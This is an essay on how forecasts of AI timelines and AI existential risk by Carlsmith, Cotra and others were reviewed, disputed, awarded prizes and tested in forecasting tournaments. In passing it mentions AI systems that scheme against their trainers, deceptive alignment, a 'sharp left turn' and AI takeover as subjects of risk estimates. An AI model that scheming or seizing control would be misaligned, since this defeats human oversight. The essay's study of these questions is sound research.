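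Lifland, a forecaster, made a similar complaint. He wanted reviewers to ask how the world could reach a "win condition", a board-game term for a position from which a player is confident of winning. Here it would mean a state in which nobody will ever release a dangerous system. He argued that Carlsmith's wording led reviewers to think about one system or a few, and so to underestimate the effect of having many developers. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one is 64%. Carlsmith agreed that the world must reach such a state, but thought that asking about good outcomes in general would bring in human misuse of AI and much else he had left out.

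The probabilities partly support Soares. His own total fell from 77% with three premises to 69% with six, and Kokotajlo's product was well below his direct estimate. Carlsmith's two versions agree more closely, but he already knew the answer when he wrote the second and had tried to keep them consistent. The method cannot explain why the reviewers disagreed so much, though. Garfinkel got 0.4% and Lifland got 30% by multiplying their probabilities for the same six premises.

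### What the reviewers' praise was worth

Garfinkel called the report "much clearer than almost all other writing on risks from misaligned AI" and was impressed by its fairness to opposing arguments. Soares found it remarkably thorough, and Aschenbrenner thanked Carlsmith for a systematic account that had clarified his own thinking. Yet Garfinkel's estimate of the risk was less than a tenth of Carlsmith's, and Soares's was at least 15 times Carlsmith's.

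Their praise is still good evidence about the reasoning. People who disagree with a conclusion have good reason to look for mistakes, and these reviewers could follow the argument, examine its steps and assign their own probabilities to them. The praise for clarity had limits, though. Garfinkel was unsure what would count as the permanent disempowerment of humanity, the event Carlsmith was trying to predict. He asked about a world run by digital copies of human minds, and Carlsmith said the answer depended on whether those copies were human and whether people had chosen that future. Two reviewers who gave different probabilities for premise 5 may therefore have had different events in mind.

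Carlsmith chose his probabilities by weighing the considerations on each side, not by deriving them from his reasoning, so a reviewer who approves of the reasoning has not vouched for the probabilities. Other careful readers of the report chose very different numbers. The reviews do show where they disagree. Nearly everyone gave at least 50% for incentives, while the answers on alignment difficulty range from 0.1% to 90%.

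The reviews improved the report less than their format suggested they would. Carlsmith wrote in several replies that he should have been clearer, but the version he posted in 2022 kept the original premises and probabilities. Much of the improvement appeared in his later work, including a report on AI systems that scheme against their trainers, in which he tried to deal more carefully with an AI's reasons for seeking power.

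### The superforecasters

The company Good Judgment recruited 21 *superforecasters*, people selected for their strong record in forecasting tournaments, to review Carlsmith's report. Some had expertise in AI. The Future Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over with a $231,000 contract.

The superforecasters answered much the same form as the earlier reviewers. Good Judgment added a question about the multiple stage fallacy, which asked whether the product of their six answers differed from the overall probability they would have given directly. The superforecasters first worked alone, then could see and challenge each other's forecasts on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could revise their forecasts one last time in May 2023.

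| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters agreed more than their overall figures suggest. Multiplying the superforecasters' first three medians gives a 42% chance that APS systems exist, that people have strong reasons to build them and that safe ones are much harder to make, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. Adding the fourth premise gives about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure by 2070, compared with his 14%. Nearly all the disagreement is about what happens after such a failure. Carlsmith put the chance that it would end in existential catastrophe at 38%, while the superforecasters' last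 two medians imply 2%.

The six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the panel's overall figure. The gap is partly because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the individual products. It may also be another sign that people give lower answers when they estimate a risk step by step.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters broader questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%, over a much longer period. Oddly, the superforecasters thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith doubted that they differ enough to explain the gap.

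Carlsmith published the individual forecasts with his reaction to them. After talking with Good Judgment, he adjusted a few entries in the public spreadsheet. One forecaster had answered twice using different definitions, so Carlsmith averaged the answers. Another forecaster's data showed 0.01% for several questions, and Carlsmith replaced these with answers he thought fitted the written review better. He explained both changes openly, and neither affected the official medians, which Good Judgment took from the final round. Even so, Carlsmith, who wrote the report, was deciding how to present some of the answers that disagreed with him.

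The results changed his view only somewhat. The written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions that take decades to resolve, where they have less of a track record. He also regarded premise 6, where his figure and theirs differed most, by 55 percentage points, as largely a question of ethics. Garfinkel had already questioned that premise by imagining AI rulers who refuse to give up power but otherwise care about human welfare and equality.

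Still, Carlsmith accepted that he couldn't ignore the panel entirely. He reasoned that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, their lower numbers had to make him less so. He also suspected that they might have known the same arguments he did and been better at weighing them, a skill that may barely show in what they wrote. If so, their reviews were a poor guide to how far he should trust their numbers.

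## 2021 to 2022: the biological anchors draft becomes a standard reference and is disputed in public

Carlsmith based the first premise of his argument partly on Cotra's draft, whose graphs she had asked readers not to circulate. Many others came to rely on the draft too. In late 2022, when it was still a folder of Google documents, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called her framework the "canonical model" of AI timelines in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022).

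### Karnofsky's essays

Holden Karnofsky, by then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, did much to bring the draft to non-specialists. In 2021 he started a blog, Cold Takes, where he argued in a series called "The Most Important Century" that AI able to do the work of scientists and engineers could make this century the most important in human history. That September, in *AI Timelines*, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

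Karnofsky's table of evidence listed only two probability estimates. He read a survey of AI researchers as implying about 50% by 2060, and Cotra's draft as implying about 50% by 2055. He cited most of the foundation's other reports in answer to people who find such dates absurd. Davidson's report of March 2021, for instance, gave only 13% by 2060, but Karnofsky used it to argue that an early arrival shouldn't surprise anyone too much. He also saw signs that the surveyed researchers weren't thinking very hard about the question, so much of the case for 2060 rested on Cotra's draft.

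Karnofsky told readers that the reports had received "significant external expert review". He wrote that machine learning researchers had reviewed Cotra's draft, neuroscientists had reviewed the brain report, and economists had reviewed the report on explosive growth. He added in a footnote that nobody had reviewed Roodman's growth model or the foundation's history of AI forecasts, and that the brain report predated the practice of publishing reviews. In place of reviews, readers of the brain report had only notes from more than 20 of Carlsmith's consultations.

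He acknowledged that some reviewers disagreed significantly, but saw no case where a report contradicted a clear expert consensus. That test is easy to pass, because a consensus seldom exists without a field of experts, and he explained in the same essay that no such field studied these questions.

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a mid-2022 critique of the essay, shows how a list of reviewers can reassure people who haven't read the reviews. Its two writers judged the reviewers credible after looking up their jobs, and said they had not analysed the reviews. Two of the seven people they listed for Cotra's draft, Hobbhahn and Jennifer Lin, had serious objections to it. They also fitted curves to the forecasts in three of Karnofsky's sources and got probabilities between 11% and 42% for 2060, all below his 50%. They still found his figure reasonable, partly because they had fitted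 the curves to 2036 and 2100 and trusted them less in between, but they asked him to explain how much weight he gave each source.

Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. But he thought waiting for a mature field could waste decades, and appealed to Cunningham's Law, the internet joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He argued that more people would try to refute his thesis if it became better known and more widely accepted. However, publicity can attract critics even without acceptance, and people who accept a forecast may act on it before the critics have finished.

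### How far the draft spread

Each year, LessWrong users vote on which older posts have held up. The results and prize announcements for 2020 posts, both published in February 2022, link to Cotra's draft. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given Carlsmith the second-highest estimate of the risk, wrote a glowing review of the draft for the vote. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, he wrote that whenever people asked for his views on timelines, he first asked whether they had read the report.

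Kokotajlo compared Cotra's framework with the models that climate scientists use, which represent the causes of temperature change. A cruder forecaster might instead extend a temperature graph, list things that could push the temperature up or down, or poll people with vaguely related credentials. He therefore objected to readers who averaged Cotra's date with dates from other methods, and wanted everyone to start from her model and adjust it.

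He praised the framework but not the date, since he thought a transformative model would need substantially less computation than Cotra estimated. He liked how little the framework assumes. Someone who believes that data is the bottleneck can enter a much higher requirement and a different trend, and still get an answer. But this flexibility is also where the comparison with climate models fails, because scientists can test a climate model against measured temperatures but have no past arrivals of transformative AI to test Cotra's against. If the model accepts any inputs, its date can only be as good as those inputs. The model is useful for finding out where two people disagree, but not for settling who is right.

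The forum page for the draft lists nearly 200 posts and comments that link to it, dated from October 2020 to July 2026. More than half are from 2021 and 2022. They include yearly surveys of AI safety research, a post on careers in AI governance and a comparison of machine learning with learning in bees. The count overstates the draft's reach, because many writers posted the same text on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and some links are criticisms or passing mentions. Nearly all the links come from those two overlapping communities, where the draft had become the usual reference.

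### Can biology date AI?

The best-known attack came in December 2021, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. It is written as an argument between Yudkowsky and a series of forecasters, the last of whom is an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy.

The first forecaster is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 he estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and bring human-level AI with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge, and that Moravec could graph only the first. In Yudkowsky's view, Cotra had replaced the computing power needed to run a brain with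 the computing power needed to train one, and still had no graph of the other two factors.

He offered an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that comparing them by computation seems more sensible only because people know less about it.

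Later that month, Karnofsky (2021) answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he would take an estimate based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, if it had begun to see and recognise speech as its power use approached the brain's, and if nobody had a better measure. He thought computation met conditions like these. This is a good answer to the analogy, since computation has a record of predicting what AI can do. But we can't tell from that record how much computation is enough for human-level AI, which is the number Cotra took from biology.

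Karnofsky mainly replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the calculation. Cotra had estimated when a project could afford one very expensive, brute-force way of building transformative AI. Somebody would probably have built it by that date, either that way or more cheaply, so her argument didn't require anyone to use the expensive method. Yudkowsky had already considered this reply, and he doubted that the expensive method would work at all. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design probably would work, given decades to refine it. Whether Cotra's date holds as an upper bound depends on who is right, and neither man argued the point at length.

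If Cotra's dates are late by design, as this defence holds, her best single guess should be earlier than her median of 2050. In a passage that Karnofsky quoted, she acknowledged this but also listed reasons for delay that the model left out. She treated the result as a rough central estimate while, in her words, "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations". The median was therefore right only if the adjustments towards earlier and later dates, which she had not calculated, cancelled out. Karnofsky described the model as a tool for informing timelines that could not produce a complete forecast alone. But Cotra later recalled that its results had been roughly her overall view in 2020, so she had used them as a forecast.

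Yudkowsky had the imaginary spokesman object that if biological estimates give no information about dates, Yudkowsky could not also say that this one was predictably too late. He granted that the objection was partly fair. He replied that the estimate was nearly worthless and that, separately, he expected AI sooner for reasons that had little to do with biology. He declined to give a probability distribution, so nobody could check the second claim against Cotra's in any detail.

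### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky also cited Platt's Law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was thirty years after her draft, and he suspected that her adjustable inputs had let her arrive at a figure that sounded reasonable.

Karnofsky replied that his own median was forty years away, and that several people he knew had drawn medians of fifteen years or less from the same report. In the comments, Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts. The line implied that a forecast made in 2020 should be more than thirty years out, but when he dropped forecasts for dates after 2100, the median was 25 years. The law is evidently loose, but it gives a reason to look for wishful choices among the inputs, which other critics then did.

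Karnofsky went further and defended Moravec's 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020. He thought that if transformative AI arrived around 2060, the prediction would still look impressive compared with the common view that nothing of the kind was coming. That is generous, since transformative AI would have taken 72 years to arrive and Moravec had allowed 22 to 32.

Yudkowsky's essay includes one of his own predictions only because Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the foundation, read a draft. Muehlhauser pointed out that in 1999, as a teenager, Yudkowsky had named 2020 as the most realistic date. Yudkowsky added the prediction with visible reluctance. A reader he had chosen made his criticism more honest, much as invited reviewers were supposed to do for the reports.

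### Whether one rate can describe progress in algorithms

Cotra had assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky calculated that, at this rate, the methods of 2021 would be about 50 times more efficient than those of 2006, so researchers should be able to repeat any feat of 2021 with 2006 methods and 50 times the computation. He thought that conclusion was plainly false. In 2006 people could not get better results by building much deeper neural networks, because the networks stopped learning.

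The most useful replies came from readers, and Scott Alexander collected them in February 2022 on his widely read blog, Astral Codex Ten. As Alexander (2022) reports in *Biological Anchors*, Carl Shulman argued that growing computing power had driven most progress, partly because researchers find new methods once they have enough of it to experiment. Mark Xu suggested that each method improves with more computation only up to a point, and that new methods mainly move that point. If so, forecasting AI from computing power doesn't require knowing which method comes next. Vanessa Kosoy wondered why a single smooth relationship should hold across such different methods.

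Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's advisers, gave figures from chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. With modern hardware, it could have spent well over a thousand times less on computation, which suggests that hardware mattered more. But he added that bigger machines alone could not bring the old software up to the standard of 2015, and by that measure software mattered far more. So Yudkowsky was right that one halving rate cannot describe a change of method. Shulman's reply is a reason to think that forecasts based on computing power can remain accurate through such changes, though chess is weak evidence for it.

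The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model depended heavily on Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, and had little basis for its rate of algorithmic progress. A simplified calculation shows how much these trends matter. If training takes 10³³ operations, it would cost ten quadrillion dollars at Alexander's 2020 price of a dollar for 10¹⁷ operations. The cost would have to fall 100,000-fold before a project with $100 billion could afford it.

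- If cheaper computing and better algorithms each halve the cost every 2.5 years, the wait is about 21 years.
- If the price of computing halves only every 3.5 years, close to the recent rate that Cotra acknowledged, the wait is about 24 years.
- If the price halves every 2.5 years but algorithms halve the cost every 16 months, as OpenAI had measured for image classifiers, the wait is about 14 years.

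A tenfold error in the requirement moves the first date by only about four years, so the trends needed at least as much scrutiny as the biology.

Cotra's anchors differ by 14 orders of magnitude in their central estimates of the computation required, yet four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050. (Alexander counted 17 orders of magnitude because he left out her thousandfold adjustment to the lifetime anchor.) The agreement made Alexander nervous, and he wondered whether such different methods were converging on the truth or whether everyone was fudging. Much of the agreement needs neither explanation, because exponential trends turn a tenfold difference in required computation into a difference of a few years.

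### The same model with other inputs

Alexander and Hobbhahn each reran Cotra's model with some inputs of their own.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Alexander, February 2022 | Hobbhahn, late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms halve the computation needed every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| The price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Operations a model needs, compared with a brain | 10 times as many | 10 times as many | about a third as many |
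| Median date | 2052 | about 2065 | about 2036 |

Alexander also cut the most that anyone would spend from 1% of national output to 0.1%, assumed slower economic growth and changed some of the weights. He concluded that his changes had little effect. But he had assumed faster progress in algorithms, which makes the predicted date earlier, as well as more expensive computing and smaller budgets, which make it later. Changes that offset each other are a poor test of whether a model is sensitive to its inputs. Hobbhahn's changes mostly moved the date in one direction, and the median shifted by 16 years.

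Hobbhahn departed most from Cotra on the brain. He thought that people learn inefficiently because they see little data and cannot learn in parallel, so a machine might match them with fewer operations. His figure cuts the training requirement about a thousandfold, under Cotra's rule that a tenfold change in a model's operations changes the requirement a hundredfold. He also reduced the weight on the evolution anchor from 10% to 3%, since modern training is far more efficient than natural selection and researchers can build in what people already know. He gave the genome anchor 1% because he saw no good reason to convert bytes of DNA into parameters. He also thought Cotra's model neglected AI's own contribution to AI research.

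Hobbhahn wrote that he collected his disagreements before finding out that they shortened the timeline. Only one of his changes, slower hardware progress, lengthened it. Outsiders can't verify the order in which he worked, but they can dispute each row of his table separately, which they can't do with a reviewer's general impression.

He also objected that Cotra gave a probability distribution for the computation required but entered the rates of progress as single fixed values, which he thought made the model overconfident. Halving the requirement every 1.3 years reduces it about 43,000-fold in twenty years, while halving it every 3.5 years reduces it only about 50-fold. Someone who considers both rates possible should therefore be more uncertain about the 2040s than the model implies, and the gap grows with every further year. Correcting for this widens the forecast in both directions,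 so it supports neither side of the argument over dates. Hobbhahn therefore gave his personal forecast, which had a median of about 2041, a wider spread than his version of the model produced.

In the end, Alexander would say only that the report had changed his mind by more than "literally zero". Its forecast date was close to those he already had from a forecasting website and an expert survey. He also doubted that moving from Cotra's view towards Yudkowsky's would change much in practice, because funders were already eager to pay for promising safety research, whether it would take five years or thirty.

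### The ingredient nobody can measure

Lin also had a more basic criticism than the choice of rates. A reader suggested that the two of them disagreed because they had different intuitions about the brain's "special sauce", a design that current methods can't reach. Lin agreed, and said this was close to one of her main points. As long as everyone is free to choose how much special sauce there is, that choice may affect the forecast more than anything else. People who think there is a lot have no reason to be persuaded by the calculation, however carefully Cotra estimated the rest.

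Like Lin, Yudkowsky doubted that existing designs would reach human level just by getting bigger, but he drew the opposite conclusion about timing. He expected researchers to find something more efficient, as they had several times before, while Lin thought they might not know where to look. Cotra's model could not be used to settle the disagreement because it included no estimate of how long it takes to find a missing idea.

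Under Karnofsky's reply, readers argued about another missing ingredient, training data. One thought GPT-3's makers had been lucky because written text came with a ready-made training task, predicting the next word, whereas nobody knew what data would teach a machine to do harder work. Another answered that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend a tenth of that on paying 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year each to produce data for five years. The first replied that this would work for tasks like translation, which look typical only because people attempted the easy tasks first. Karnofsky's defence of the bound assumed that problems like this one would be solved in the decades before 2050, which is plausible but is again a judgment from outside the model.

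### Cotra changes her date

In August 2022, after Yudkowsky, Alexander and Lin had published their essays, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo had argued for a change in that direction, and Lin had argued for the opposite. The change is weak evidence that any of them persuaded her, because she had also had two more years to watch the technology improve. Some months later, Hobbhahn wrote that his disagreements still applied to her updated view, even though his own median was within about a year of hers.

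It is also hard to credit the change to public criticism rather than invited review, since Lin and Hobbhahn were both listed reviewers and public critics. But the forums let critics answer one another, which the folder of reviews did not. Shulman, Kosoy, Xu and Christiano did so within a single discussion, where each could correct a weak argument from another. In 2020 Roodman had questioned how Cotra combined her anchors, and nobody outside could respond until 2022.

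Unlike reviewers who had agreed to read a report, volunteers also chose what to read and when. Lin posted her review six months after writing it, and Hobbhahn published his critique only after FTX's collapse ended the prize contest he had meant to enter. Yudkowsky had the character representing him say he was too tired to read another such report "in full attentive detail". Karnofsky filled about half of his reply with quotations because he thought Yudkowsky had misrepresented Cotra and wanted to avoid doing the same to Yudkowsky.

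Yudkowsky's essay argued that a long, careful report gains authority from its alternative calculations and admissions of doubt even if its method is worthless, a charge that no reviewer could have resolved by correcting the draft. Karnofsky protested that the foundation had posted the report as a draft for comment and had never pushed to have it treated as "a fancy report". That was true of how the foundation published it, but three months earlier he had presented the same draft to general readers as expert-reviewed evidence for his dates. Yudkowsky later extended the complaint to funding in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, where he asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT, anyone who expected AI much sooner had been allowed to direct substantial funds. He admitted that he was an outsider who did not know the foundation's internal history.

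## 2022 to 2023: prizes and forecasting tournaments as paid criticism

In 2022 and 2023 two funders tried to find critics another way, by offering money to anyone who could change their minds. An open prize can attract people the funder has never heard of, and it rewards them for finishing the work. But the funder picks the winners, so the money goes to critics who persuade the funder, whether or not they are right.

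### The Future Fund's offer

The larger offer came from the Future Fund, the FTX-backed foundation that also started the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report. The fund now employed Nick Beckstead, who had collected the earlier reviews of that report for Open Philanthropy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written one of them. On 23 September 2022, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's beliefs about AI, in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*. They thought others had not scrutinised those beliefs enough, and that the whole subject might turn out to be "a misguided sideshow".

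The biggest prizes depended on three probabilities that Beckstead himself had assigned. The fund defined AGI roughly as AI that can do, for $25 an hour or less, any job a person can do.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
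| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The fund offered the same sums for arguments in either direction, but an essay arguing for more danger had to shift the odds more. Lowering a probability from 15% to 3% divides the odds by about six, while raising it to 75% multiplies them by 17. The fund set no upper threshold for the probability of AGI by 2100.

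Beckstead relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's reports for these numbers. He found Carlsmith's estimates reasonable, though perhaps somewhat low overall. Carlsmith's six premises imply a risk of about 8% once APS systems are possible, so an essay that persuaded Beckstead to adopt Carlsmith's original figures would have just missed the $500,000 prize. Beckstead also wrote that the published reviews of Carlsmith's report had helped him "to varying degrees" but would not have won large prizes, so evidently none had changed his probabilities by close to the amounts in the table. The team listed a 2021 work by Ben Garfinkel among the critiques that might have earned a smaller prize of $200,000.

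Beckstead and his colleagues acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. They therefore promised a second panel of superforecasters, chosen by Good Judgment, who could recommend prizes for entries the fund had wrongly passed over. But the superforecasters would read only a selection of popular or nominated entries, and the fund did not plan to read everything either. It would rely partly on people it trusted to point out entries that deserved attention, which favoured writers those people already knew.

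FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, before the deadline, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes would very probably never be paid, and suggested that entrants save their work for a contest at Open Philanthropy.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (2022) had announced that contest in advance on 21 November and accepted anything published since the day the Future Fund made its offer. The prizes totaled $225,000, less than a sixth of the Future Fund's largest single award. Entrants could estimate either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability that AGI, if it arrived by 2070, would cause an existential catastrophe through loss of control.

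Under Open Philanthropy's rules, a panel of its employees would choose the winners. Two-thirds of the marks were for changing a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying the concepts. The foundation kept the judges' names secret so that nobody could tailor an entry to one person's opinions, but it published the range of their estimates, which ran from 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from 5% to 50% for the risk of catastrophe. The first range exactly matches the Future Fund's thresholds for a $500,000 prize, so colleagues at one foundation already disagreed by as much as the Future Fund had hoped an outstanding essay would move it.

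David Thorstad, who had given the lowest estimate in the reviews of Carlsmith's report, asked for a broader panel of judges. He wrote that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally appoint one or two of its own people and fill the other places with leading researchers. He thought a contest judged by a like-minded group would mostly confirm what the group already believed. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, shared the worry about groupthink and admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. But Open Philanthropy wanted to update its own thinking, and he said outsiders would find it harder to represent the judges' views. Other readers agreed that nobody was better placed than the judges to say what Open Philanthropy found informative.

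Thorstad answered that an argument can be compelling even if Open Philanthropy doesn't find it so. Schukraft's choice was sensible if the contest was a research tool for the foundation, but readers needed the outside judges Thorstad wanted if they were to treat a prize as a sign of quality.

The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners that September:

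- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow ($50,000) argued that financial markets do not expect advanced AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years. People who expected to be far richer soon, or dead, would have less reason to save, so interest rates would be higher.
- Quintin Pope ($50,000) argued that evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up.
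- David Wheaton ($37,500) put the chance of deceptive alignment by default, the scheming in training that had worried Carlsmith, below 1%.
- Zach Freitas-Groff ($37,500) based starting probabilities for an AI catastrophe or takeover on reference classes, meaning groups of comparable past cases.
- Michael Cohen ($25,000) argued that AI trained to imitate people probably poses no existential threat.
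- Alex Bates ($25,000) examined how uncertainty about the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk.

Bates's subject matters for any forecast that multiplies probabilities, as Carlsmith's does. Suppose each of six premises is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. The average product is 1.6%, the same as for six premises at 50%, but the median is 0.07%. Seven of the 64 possible combinations account for almost nine-tenths of the average. A funder in this position probably faces very little risk, but has a small chance of facing a great deal.

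A reader asked how much the contest had changed the foundation's views. Schukraft replied that, even among the employees who had judged it, he would not interpret the entries "as collectively moving our views a ton". He had also written that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a claim they rejected. Changing beliefs counted for two-thirds of the score, so the winning entries probably did change beliefs, but only a little or only on particular points.

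### The persuasion tournament

In the same announcement, Schukraft gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. He called the report the "best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament specifically. In December 2022, after the forecasts were in, it recommended two grants to the institute worth $6.3 million over three years.

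Of the tournament's 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. They first forecast alone, then joined teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts. The institute could not reward correct forecasts about human extinction in 2100, so it paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

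By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, according to figures from The Economist quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reported that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active. Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates.

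People whose own views are common find it easier to guess what others think, so that last finding may not mean that the sceptics understood the subject better. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, a version of the study in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how high others would put it. They suggested that participants had looked for evidence to confirm their views because forecasts of such distant events would bring no embarrassing feedback.

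The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The way a question is asked may also greatly affect the answers. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds and gave different examples. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested that.

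In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about it, to find out what they really disagreed about. Schukraft had told Thorstad that he was working on a project like this, so the contest was not the foundation's only attempt to engage with sceptics.

### The superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

Some of the tournament's questions closely resembled inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) replaced Cotra's numbers for those inputs with the superforecasters' medians but kept Cotra's estimate of the computation needed for transformative AI.

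| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2.5 years (2 years until 2040) | 8.4 years |
| The price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Better algorithms halve the computation needed every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

These changes lowered the model's probability that enough computation would be available by 2050 from just under half to about 20%, and moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090. The new spending assumptions made the most difference. By 2040, the largest training run would cost about $180 billion on Cotra's assumptions and about $130 million on the superforecasters'.

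The comparison is rough, partly because the tournament asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The superforecasters also did not accept Cotra's framework. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they put the chance of transformative AI, defined as annual growth above 15%, at 3.75% by 2070, while their inputs produced 35% in the model. They also put the chance of the same event by 2100 at 3%. An event cannot be less likely to happen by a later date, so they had probably not thought very hard about at least one of the questions. They gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, whereas the Good Judgment panel gave it 40% some months later.

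The superforecasters' forecast of training costs proved too low almost at once. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar cited an estimate by Epoch AI that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $50 million to train in 2022. That was already more than the median superforecaster expected anyone to spend by the end of 2024. Cotra's forecast for 2020 had been too high, at $20 million when GPT-3 cost $4.6 million, though she expected companies to have more expensive models that they did not release. Hadshar guessed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost about $650 million, which was less than Cotra's figure but nearly 20 times the superforecasters' figure for 2024.

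Daniel Kokotajlo, who had reviewed Hadshar's analysis before publication, was baffled that the superforecasters were so far off. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and he said that about half of it was computing. He also thought the exercise left out the most important input, the amount of computation required. When he changed only that input in Cotra's model, he got a median of about 2030. Hadshar agreed that this input mattered more, but pointed out that for anyone who accepts Cotra's estimate of it, using the superforecasters' numbers still makes the date 40 years later.

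Other short-range forecasts about AI were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers 38 questions that had resolved. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The low AI forecasts are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' dates for AI, but a weaker reason to distrust their 0.38%, which also depends on what people would do about a dangerous system.

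### Did the prizes favour one kind of critic?

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of giving all the contest's money to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. He said that anyone who understood the organisation could have predicted this, and that events had since contradicted those arguments. The accusation was part of his wider complaint about what the foundation funded.

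He was right about the winners. Judging by their titles, the essays by Pope, Wheaton and Cohen argue against particular reasons for alarm, and the essay on markets suggests a later date. The other two titles don't show which way the essays argue, but Schukraft had said that the winners as a group were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges. Including the tournament report, in which superforecasters gave low estimates, the money for sceptical work came to $300,000.

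Schukraft thought this unsurprising, since the judges wanted the best challenges to a worldview that took AI risk seriously. But a judge who gave AGI by 2043 a 10% chance could be too low or too high, and an essay arguing for 60% would have challenged every judge on the panel. Schukraft's explanation makes sense only if challenging the foundation meant arguing for less worry, which is close to what Yudkowsky alleged.

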